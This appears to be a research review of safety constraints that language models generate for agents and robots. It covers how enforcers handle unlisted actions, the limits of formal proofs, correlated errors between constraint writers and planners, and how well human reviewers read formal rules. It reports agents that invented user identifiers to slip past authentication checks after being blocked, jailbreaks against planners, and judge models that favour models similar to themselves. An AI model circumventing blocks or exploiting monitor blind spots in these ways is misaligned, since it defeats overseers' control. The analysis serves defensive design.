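Revision works very well when every mistake is immediately and correctly labeled. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks whether a proposed move in a game is legal. Illegal moves had caused 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition. After each trial, the model received up to five failed moves with their error messages and rewrote the program.

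Training took 14.5 rounds of revision on average. In new trials of 145 games, every move was legal. The checker also helped the model play better, and the model beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

This tests whether moves are legal, not whether they cause harm. It also doesn't directly count legal moves that the checker wrongly rejected, so a checker that allowed only one legal move per turn could still score 100%. The wins suggest that Gemini's checkers weren't that restrictive, though.

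### Who decides what counts as an error

Outside games, the verdicts are less certain, and they come from very different sources.

| System | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|
| AutoSpec | People labelled the records by hand |
| AgentSpec | Benchmark categories, with the researchers inspecting flagged code |
| AgentGuard (Chen and Cong) | Test code that the agent's own model wrote |
| AgentGuard (Dai and Wang) | Human reviewers |
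| AGrail | Language models during revision, benchmark labels for the final scores |
| VEPA | Benchmark labels, revealed after each batch |
| AutoHarness | The game's software |

People can reasonably label the same action differently. Wang and colleagues inspected 24 programs from RedCode-Exec's category for unsafe deserialization, a way of loading stored data that can run hidden code. They judged all 24 harmless and let them run. Ma and colleagues took unsafe records from all 25 of the benchmark's categories, presumably including this one. A revision loop would revise the rules to permit such programs under the first set of labels and to block them under the second.

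The robot results may show the same effect. AgentSpec's hand-written rules prevented every hazard in Wang and colleagues' test but missed 35 of 52 unsafe records in Ma and colleagues', although both tests used tasks from the same benchmark. The tests used different agents, but they also defined "unsafe" differently. Ma and colleagues' definition included approaching a danger zone without precautions.

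Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping 10% of the labels at random. VEPA still did best, with an F1 score of about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail. Random errors are relatively easy to handle because they rarely all support the same wrong rule, but a reviewer who always approves the same dangerous shortcut would provide consistent evidence for allowing it.

### Harms that leave few records

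VEPA's protection against bad labels is to wait for more evidence. It counts the records that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and models the rule's error rate as

Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

This is a probability distribution that narrows as records accumulate, where α₀ and β₀ represent the assumptions made before any records arrive. The rule takes effect only if a cautious upper estimate of its error rate is below a set limit.

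As an invented example, suppose that α₀ and β₀ are both 1, the estimate uses 90% confidence, and the limit is 10%. With no contradictions, the upper estimate is 54% after two supporting records, 19% after ten and 9.9% after 21. A rule against a harm that has happened twice would therefore remain inactive until 19 more cases appeared, which is too late if the harm is a deleted database. VEPA lets designers set different limits for rules that block and rules that allow, so they could activate a block on less evidence, but they would have to accept more surplus constraints.

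More records of old failures don't necessarily prepare a system for new ones, but *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In its system, a language model revises an agent's defences after failed runs, and a benchmark's grading software judges which runs failed. Held-out attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when instructions were hidden in outside content and 15.4% of the time when harmful requests were made directly. The revised defences also did better than hand-built ones against an attacker who kept rewriting the prompt in response to the agent's behaviour, although the attacker's goal stayed the same throughout.

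*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a developer's study of 118 failures logged during everyday work with coding agents. The largest class of failure kept recurring after the developer added new checks. One guard, which searched commands for forbidden text, blocked a harmless documentation edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command. The same false alarm happened again weeks later, during the study.

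## How an error in a generated constraint reaches the system it binds

The guard that blocked a harmless documentation edit applied its rule correctly both times, but the rule itself was wrong. When ordinary code enforces a generated constraint, it carries out the constraint exactly as written, so a mistake usually comes from an earlier step. The source material may be wrong or incomplete. The constraint writer may misread what the user wants, or read it correctly but write the wrong formal rule. The rule may also apply to the wrong object or argument.

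### One email permission, from request to enforcement

One entry in the policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian published for Alice's office agent has several of these problems. Alice asked the agent to get her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. Ideally, the agent could write only to people who had sent her an urgent message. The constraint writer couldn't set that limit because it had a list of email addresses but not the emails.

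It wrote a broader limit instead. According to its stated reason, the recipient must be on the list of work users and the subject must contain "urgent". The first condition is a sensible substitute, but the second misreads the request. Alice cared whether the incoming message was urgent, not whether the reply's subject line used the word. If a colleague emails her with the subject "Server down", the policy blocks a reply with the subject "Re: Server down".

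The translation into code introduced another error. Although the constraint writer had the list of addresses, it wrote a text pattern that accepts any address at work.com. The check is even looser because the code uses Python's `re.search`, which looks for a match anywhere in the address. The table shows the effect on three invented recipients.

| Recipient | Does the stated reason permit it? | Does the code permit it? |
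|---|---|---|
| `bob@work.com`, on the list | Yes | Yes |
| `temp@work.com`, not on the list | No | Yes |
| `eve@work.com.example.net`, outside the company | No | Yes |

Ending the pattern with a dollar sign, which marks the end of the text in this notation, would exclude the third address but not the second.

The prototype's conditions also rely on the agent always supplying the sender as the first argument, the recipient as the second and the subject as the third. If an agent put an optional argument first, the code would compare the recipient pattern with the wrong text.

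The code checks an email without using Alice's request or the stated reason. If it blocks "Re: Server down", it returns the reason to the agent, which can add "urgent" to the subject and try again. A hijacked agent could add the word just as easily, so this condition hinders honest work and offers little protection.

Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that each reason matches its conditions. They also suggest giving the reasons a fixed structure so that software could compare the two. This comparison would catch the recipient mismatch but miss the error in the subject condition, because there the reason and the pattern agree and both are wrong.

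### When no rule covers an action

A missing entry stops useful work if the enforcer blocks actions that aren't on its list, and permits harm if the enforcer allows them.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for blocking by default in a 1975 paper, parts of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides on computer security. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access and may go unnoticed because everything still works. Amazon's gateway for agents follows this advice and blocks every tool call that no policy allows, according to the Amazon Web Services article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

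| System | An action that no rule covers | Example of what an omission could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues' semantic filter | Goes ahead, unless it causes a collision or exceeds a joint limit | The arm carries water over a laptop |
| RoboGuard | Goes ahead | The robot drives into a region where a person is sitting |
| AEGIS | Goes ahead | The gripper hits an obstacle the model didn't name |
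| AgentSpec | Goes ahead | A destructive command runs |
| Agent-C | Goes ahead | A refund goes to the wrong account |
| Conseca | Stops | The agent can't create a file it needs |
| Progent | Stops | The agent can't post a summary |
| Amazon's AgentCore gateway | Stops | The agent can't issue a valid refund |

The robot systems allow any action that no constraint forbids, since a list of every safe movement would be very hard to write. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' physical tests, the robot's map started empty, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. After the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that prevented a collision.

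Even systems that block by default do so only for the kind of item they list, such as tools. Conseca blocks unlisted tools, but any argument of a listed tool may take any value unless the policy sets a condition on it. Alice's policy limits an email's sender, recipient and subject but not its body, so a permitted email could contain confidential text.

Blocking also works well only if the agent responds sensibly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which the enforcer intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The study used two fairly small open-weight models and nobody has replicated its figures, so Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low. They add that a mistaken rule could have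 the same effect, because an agent blocked from a legitimate action may also try to get around the block.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a situation needs n constraints and the constraint writer finds each one with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all of them is

rⁿ

The table applies this to the recall that Brunke and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, which was 99% with separate prompts and 78% with a single prompt.

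| Constraints needed | All present at 99% recall | All present at 78% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 78% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.06% |

Even at 99% recall, about one in ten situations that need ten constraints would be missing at least one. Getting all ten 99% of the time would require a recall of about 99.9%. The 99% figure is only a rough estimate, since the test set had just over 50 constraints. If the true recall were 97%, all ten would be present only 74% of the time.

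The errors may not be independent, because several constraints often depend on the same fact. If the perception software labels a laptop as a tray, the language model never gets a question about a laptop, and both "laptop, above" and "laptop, caution" are missing. Errors then cluster in fewer scenes. In the extreme case, all ten constraints are present or missing together, and 99% recall means a complete set in 99% of scenes and no constraints in the other 1%.

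If each of the ten constraints has a 99% chance of being present, the chance of a complete set is between 90% and 99%, however the errors are related. If each has a 78% chance, the chance of a complete set could be anywhere from zero to 78%. In practice, recall varies by hazard, and an average can hide this. A model might nearly always include the constraint that protects laptops but almost never include one for a rarer danger, which would be a serious problem for a robot that met that danger every day.

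Precision determines the number of surplus constraints. At 60% precision, a robot with 100 active constraints has 60 that it needs and 40 that it doesn't. If recall is 99%, the scene requires about 61 constraints, so on average fewer than one is missing.

Some of the 40 unnecessary constraints would only slow the arm down or close off space it wasn't going to use. But suppose each has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of blocking a particular harmless route. The probability that the route stays open would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

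### Why a proof doesn't remove the error

If φ is the generated formula and S stands for real safety, the full argument for a plan's safety is:

the plan satisfies φ, and φ implies S, so the plan satisfies S

The theorems for RoboGuard and Agent-C establish the first part but not the second.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the stricter standard that a policy translated from ordinary language should allow exactly the actions its source allows, in every situation the agent can reach. Software can't check this with certainty because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automated judgment about its meaning may be wrong.

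Dantas and colleagues warn that verification can give false assurance. A model checker, software that tests a plan or system against a formula, may report no violations in a dangerous plan because the formula is wrong. That result could be worse than no check if it leads people to drop other precautions.

RoboGuard's remaining failures were of this kind. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, some of the missing constraints involved complicated rules about the order of events, and others depended on recognising that an ordinary object could be dangerous, such as a hammer used as a weapon. If the formula doesn't mention the hammer, the robot can fetch it for an attacker without violating any constraint.

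Newer models make similar mistakes when they write specifications for computer programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a description of a task and a program meant to perform it. Each model wrote a formal specification, and a verifier checked the program against it. The test set had 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones.

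| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 |

About one in five programs that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications were wrong, as were about half of those that passed with the other two models' specifications. These proportions would be lower in a collection with fewer incorrect programs. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have worsened their performance. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes, its specification copied the program's mistaken behaviour. In the other six, it was too weak to rule out the mistake.

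A specification can pass verification while constraining almost nothing. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a short program that switches letters between upper and lower case. The verifier accepted a generated specification that covered only lowercase letters and allowed any capital letter as the result, so "a" could become "Q". It also accepted an empty specification, which places no limit on the result and would be equivalent to an empty list of prohibitions for an agent.

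### Which errors the usual checks can catch

Developers can check a generated constraint by asking the model the same question several times, having software look for contradictions, or trying the constraint on test cases, and each check suits different errors.

| Error | Majority vote | Contradiction check | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete source | No | Rarely | Yes, if the tester has better information |
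| Misread request | Only if most answers read it correctly | Rarely | Yes, if the tester knows what the user meant |
| Occasional slip in translation | Usually | Only if it creates a logical fault | Yes, if a test covers it |
| Wrong object or argument | Not if every answer uses the same wrong label | Rarely | Yes, if the test uses realistic objects or data |

Brunke and colleagues' filter takes a majority vote of a model's answers. If a model gets a question wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if it gets the question wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors the model makes occasionally but increases those it makes more often than not. Comparing repeated translations has the same effect.

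RoboGuard's results suggest that voting would sometimes correct few errors. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, raising the temperature left the attack success rate unchanged at 4.3%, so randomness probably caused few of those failures. Without written reasoning, the higher temperature doubled the rate, so voting might have helped more.

A designer worried mainly about missing constraints could keep any constraint that at least one of the five answers called for. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, this would miss only 0.03% of needed constraints. But it would also add a constraint in 67% of the cases that needed none, which might leave a robot with very few places to move.

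Contradiction checks look for faults in the rules themselves. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule applies only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible. The author meant "or". Another rule allows discounts on orders of at least 100 items and also on orders of fewer than 100, so it allows them all. In a third example, one rule allows refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for them. The prohibition takes priority, so Gold customers get no refunds.

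Such a check can't detect that a refund limit of $10,000 should have been $1,000, because both are logically possible. Alice's recipient pattern would pass for the same reason. The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an extra condition that appears to make a policy stricter permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. The comparison shows that the new version is looser, but someone still has to decide whether it should be.

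Test cases can supply the missing information about what the rule should do. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several versions of a specification for the same task. The program passed verification with each version, but tests exposed the incorrect ones. The method also uses negative tests, which the specification should reject. If the verifier accepts one, the model has to try again.

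Four tests would expose the errors in Alice's policy. They would check that it allows an urgent reply to `bob@work.com` and the reply headed "Re: Server down", and that it blocks email to the other two addresses in the earlier table.

Tests cover only the cases that someone has thought of. To find RoboGuard's missing constraint on the hammer, a tester would have to realise that the hammer could be a weapon, which the constraint writer failed to do. Even a large number of tests can be inconclusive. In the program study, Wang and colleagues used up to 40 tests per specification but couldn't reliably classify 303 of the 727 well-formed specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for incorrect programs. Some of these specifications were too complex for the testing software.

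Developers can also test a policy on ordinary work before enforcing it. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what the policy would have decided without blocking anything. This makes unnecessary constraints easy to find, because each needless refusal appears in the log. The mode is much less useful for finding missing constraints, because it would record a harmful action as allowed, and someone would have to notice it among the legitimate actions after the harm had occurred.

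## When the constraint writer and the constrained model make the same mistakes

A missing constraint does no harm unless the constrained model tries to do what the constraint should have forbidden. If the constraint writer forgets the laptop but the controller steers the cup around it anyway, the laptop stays dry. An accident requires both models to fail on the same case, so even an imperfect constraint writer can make a system much safer. How much safer depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

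### Why the error rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the constraint writer omits a needed constraint in a share p_W of cases, and the constrained model proposes the action that the constraint would have blocked in a share p_C. Then

P(both fail) = p_W × p_C + covariance

The covariance is how often the two fail together minus how often they would if their failures were independent. It is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure.

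The models don't have to influence each other for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, using programs that different people write from the same requirements. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random work separately, so the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

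P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability that two separately developed programs both fail on a randomly chosen input is the sum of two terms. The first is what that probability would be if their failures were independent. The second arises because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

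Suppose two models each fail half the time on the same difficult 10% of cases and never on the rest. If their failures within the difficult cases are independent, both fail in 10% × ½ × ½ = 2.5% of all cases. Each model fails 5% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail in only 0.25%, a tenth as many. Adding a third model like these helps much less than you would expect from its overall error rate.

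| Models that must all fail | If every case is equally hard | If 10% of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |

If each case calls for one constraint, the constraint writer in this example has 95% recall. But the constrained model attempts dangerous actions only in the hard cases, and when it does, the constraint is missing half the time. Recall averaged over all cases therefore overstates the protection.

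The covariance can also be negative. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. If the constraint writer's difficult 10% of cases didn't overlap with the constrained model's, the two would never fail together, whereas they sometimes would if their failures were independent.

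### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by running several independently written versions and taking the majority answer. In the best-known test of this idea, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

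Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so separating the programmers hadn't prevented shared faults. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the requirements to fix ambiguities that the Research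 Triangle Institute ran into during an earlier experiment, and they didn't think unclear wording caused the shared faults. They cautioned that the result came from one small program, and concluded that multiple versions may still help, though less than if the versions failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, they generated 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

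Switching to a different agent system did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55% of those from different systems failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of those from the same system.

Majority voting among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the failures in the 387 average came from one very faulty program, which the other two in a group could outvote. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed 419 because voting couldn't remove a mistake that two of its members shared.

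### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

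Two models being from the same company raised this agreement by only 2 points in the first collection and 7 in the second, after adjusting for other characteristics, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with

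similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than their accuracy implies. The team grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group that came from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

They also had nine models judge written answers from other models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. An enforcer that is a language model could show the same leniency towards a similar planner, although the experiment tested answers to questions, not actions.

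Studies from 2026 found large overlaps in other kinds of task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judging models had an average error correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so they had a common bias as well as common difficulties.

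*Hidden Clones* (2026) is relevant to robots because it covers vision-language models. The average correlation across 17 of these models was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The overlap isn't always this large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The same two brands looked very similar in another study, which used a different task and a different measure.

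The correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. But on 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models got each question right.

### From multiple-choice answers to constraints

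The evidence from multiple-choice questions applies best to systems such as Brunke and colleagues' filter, which queries the model about one object and one spatial relation at a time. Other constraint writers often have to think of the hazard themselves, without a list of possible answers. RoboGuard's gets only general rules and a map, so its work is more like writing a program from requirements. The experiment with coding agents, in which models also shared mistakes in open-ended work, is a better comparison for RoboGuard.

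The models compared in these studies also had the same task. A constraint writer looks for dangers, while a planner tries to achieve a goal, so their errors may overlap less than those of two models answering the same question.

Which shared mistakes cause accidents depends on whether the constraints are prohibitions or permissions. With prohibitions, an accident happens when both models overlook the same danger. With permissions, both models usually have to make the same specific mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a salary report to "the team", meaning four managers. If the agent picks the whole department's mailing list but the constraint writer permits only the sales team's address, the code blocks the email and the user finds out. If both models pick the department's list, the code allows the email and the whole department receives the report.

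The rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer is therefore more informative for permissions than for prohibitions. If both models misread the recipient in 2.5% of cases and agree on the wrong one 60% of the time, the report goes to the wrong people in 1.5% of cases. In the other 1%, the policy blocks the mistaken email. (These figures only illustrate the calculation, since nobody took the 60% from a test of email recipients.)

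### One model in two roles

RoboGuard used GPT-4o as both planner and constraint writer, yet it cut the rate of unsafe plans under attack from 92.3% to 2.3%. This is consistent with the theory, because a jailbreak makes a case difficult only for the model that reads it, and the constraint writer never saw the attacker's prompt. The constraint writer also had a different task.

If an attack makes the planner fail almost every time, the chance that both models fail is close to the chance that the constraint writer fails, however correlated their failures are. The result therefore mainly measures the constraint writer's accuracy, and is weak evidence about whether the two roles would make the same mistakes when there is no attack.

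The harmful requests that Ravichandran and colleagues made without a jailbreak are a better clue. The planner refused nearly all of them. Without RoboGuard, 1.3% led to unsafe plans, and with it 0.2% did, so RoboGuard missed about 15% of the unsafe plans. When the planner was jailbroken, RoboGuard missed about 2.5%. Correlated failure would produce this pattern, because a harmful request that the planner accepts without a jailbreak is probably one whose danger is hard to recognise. But 1.3% of 210 runs is only about three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

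| Cause of failure | Does separating the roles help? |
|---|---|
| A user's prompt tricks the planner | Yes, because the constraint writer doesn't read the prompt |
| The planner loses track of a rule during a long task | Yes, because software checks the formula every time |
| The map labels a person as furniture | No, because both roles rely on the same map |
| The model doesn't recognise that a hammer can be a weapon | Usually not, because both roles have the same knowledge |

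The last two causes are the most worrying in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking the robot.

A model can omit a constraint even when it has the relevant knowledge. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before producing the formulas, about two-thirds fewer attacks succeeded than when it wrote them directly. The model was the same in both conditions, so it must have had knowledge that it didn't use without the reasoning. Better prompts can fix this kind of omission without a second model, but they can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

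No experiment on the systems discussed here shows how much a constraint writer from a different model family would help. Such an experiment would compare two equally accurate constraint writers, one from the constrained model's family and one from another. Ravichandran and colleagues varied the reasoning, the randomness and the general rules, but always used GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues tried several models as Progent's constraint writer, and attacks remained rare with all of them. But changing the model also changes the constraint writer's accuracy, and those attacks relied on planted instructions, not on misconceptions that the agent and the constraint writer shared. ASIMOV's adversary test reversed a model's values through its prompt but left its factual knowledge unchanged, so the test doesn't address the question either.

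### A filter that depends on the controller's attention

Park and colleagues' filter links the constraint to the constrained model more closely than any of the others. The controller, π0.5, contains many attention heads, components that give some parts of an image more weight than others. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four practice episodes and chose one that usually concentrates on the robot's target object.

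At each step, the filter adds up this head's attention to each object over several recent images and divides the total by the object's apparent size, so that objects don't score higher just for being large. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If none does, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper away from the obstacles.

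The table gives averages over four groups of tasks from SafeLIBERO, the benchmark Hu and colleagues used for AEGIS, with moving obstacles added. The comparison filter received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it.

| Measure | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, still obstacles | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
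| Completed safely, still obstacles | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Completed safely, moving obstacles | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

The attention-guided filter was far better with moving obstacles, but the comparison doesn't show that it is safe to rely on the controller's attention. Much of the advantage must come from tracking the objects, which the other filter didn't do. A fairer test would add tracking to a filter that identifies the target independently.

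The design's weakness is that one mistake can affect both the action and the constraint. If the controller misreads an instruction and reaches for a wine glass instead of the milk, its attention will probably be on the glass. The filter then removes the glass from the list of obstacles, leaving it unprotected as the gripper approaches. Treating every object as an obstacle helps when the attention is scattered, but not when it is concentrated on the wrong object.

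Park and colleagues' measurements suggest that the signal is less reliable when the controller is performing poorly. They recorded attention in 80 episodes of long tasks without using it to control the filter. Early attention to the correct object was weaker in episodes that later failed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one would have stronger attention 89% of the time. A failed task doesn't always involve a collision, but weak attention could serve as a warning to stop or ask for help.

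### Making the failures less alike

Using a different model as the constraint writer doesn't guarantee different mistakes, even if it comes from another model family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes that model family is not a consistent source of diversity among judges. Retraining the same base model with a different random seed added the equivalent of only about a tenth of an independent judge.

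*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that choosing an auditing model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. The benefit depended instead on how much the models disagreed in practice. Among six arrangements, the one with the least overlap in errors improved accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3 points for the one with the most overlap.

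Developers would therefore do better to measure the overlap directly. They could run the constrained model in a simulator without a filter, record the cases where it acts dangerously, and count how many of the constraints needed in those cases each candidate constraint writer omits. Here is an invented comparison for a controller that fails in 5% of ordinary cases.

| Constraint writer | Misses overall | Misses when the controller fails | Both fail, ordinary use | Both fail if a jailbreak always succeeds |
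|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the controller | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Less accurate, but independent | 8% | 8% | 0.4% | 8% |

The less accurate constraint writer is much better in ordinary use but worse under attack, because an attack makes the controller fail in easy cases as well as hard ones. A team that expects both ordinary failures and attacks could use both constraint writers and enforce every constraint that either one writes, though this would produce more surplus constraints.

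Different inputs can prevent some failures even if the model stays the same. For example, giving the constraint writer the camera image instead of the planner's map would prevent one wrong label from misleading both. A separate sensor that detects people would be better still, since two vision-language models might misread the same image. Littlewood and Miller's result is also a reason to use safeguards that work by a different method, such as a limit on the robot's force, which reduces the harm from a collision whether or not any model recognised the person.

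None of this supplies a fact that every model lacks. Records of real accidents might, because they describe what has injured people rather than what a model predicts could. Sermanet and colleagues used hospital injury reports to write test questions for ASIMOV, and developers could use similar records to build a list of hazards for the constraint writer to check against each scene. Ravichandran and colleagues tried other sets of general rules with RoboGuard, but not a detailed list like this, so its effect on RoboGuard is unknown. The model would still have to connect a report about a fallen heater with the heater in front of the robot. Injury reports also contain little about accidents that only a robot would cause. People could add those from experience, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that people working separately can also overlook the same things.

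## What human reviewers can check, and at what cost

A reviewer who reads the constraints before they take effect might notice a danger that both models overlooked. To approve a policy like the one for Alice's email agent, the reviewer has to judge whether each constraint is right, whether its formal text matches the stated reason, and whether anything is missing.

A reviewer who knows what Alice asked for could spot the mistaken "urgent" condition, but would need some knowledge of text patterns to notice that the recipient pattern allows more addresses than its stated reason supports. The policy also sets no limit on an email's body, and no line in it would alert a reviewer to that.

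Missing constraints are the hardest errors to find. A reviewer can check a written constraint against the request, but to find a missing one, they have to work out for themselves what the task requires, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

Reviewing everything also takes a long time. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day, each task has its own policy with eight constraints, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each constraint:

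200 × 8 × 20 seconds = 32,000 seconds, or almost nine hours

This review takes more than a normal working day and covers only the constraints the model wrote. Spending two more minutes per task looking for constraints the model may have missed would add almost seven hours.

### How well people read formal rules

Researchers often describe formal rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then tested the claim on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

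The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical quantities and time limits. Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag and a rule that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win and, if not, whether the rule was impossible to satisfy or allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases after some instruction and practice.

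Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the rules in the full set were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that were too weak to prevent a loss, which were in effect missing a constraint. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without looking for a losing one.

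Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the people who had it were as confident when wrong as when right.

The game was new to participants, and a wrong answer cost them only a small bonus, so practised reviewers with more at stake might do better. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, in which people practise a skill instead of only reading about it, would help. Overall accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

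People do better when they only have to explain what a short formula means. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 90 students to develop questions about linear temporal logic (LTL), then tested three more groups. Most of the questions were about a panel of three coloured lights.

| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
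| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", so a rule meant to apply throughout might apply only at the start. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused U with W.

People made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which is a reason to have a model write the rules and a person review them. But a reviewer who can explain every formula correctly may still not notice that the formulas together allow an accident. Siu and colleagues tested something closer to whether reviewers notice this.

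### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) summarises earlier research on software permissions and privacy notices, which found that people often overlook or misunderstand permissions and that repeated notices create a burden that may make further prompts less effective.

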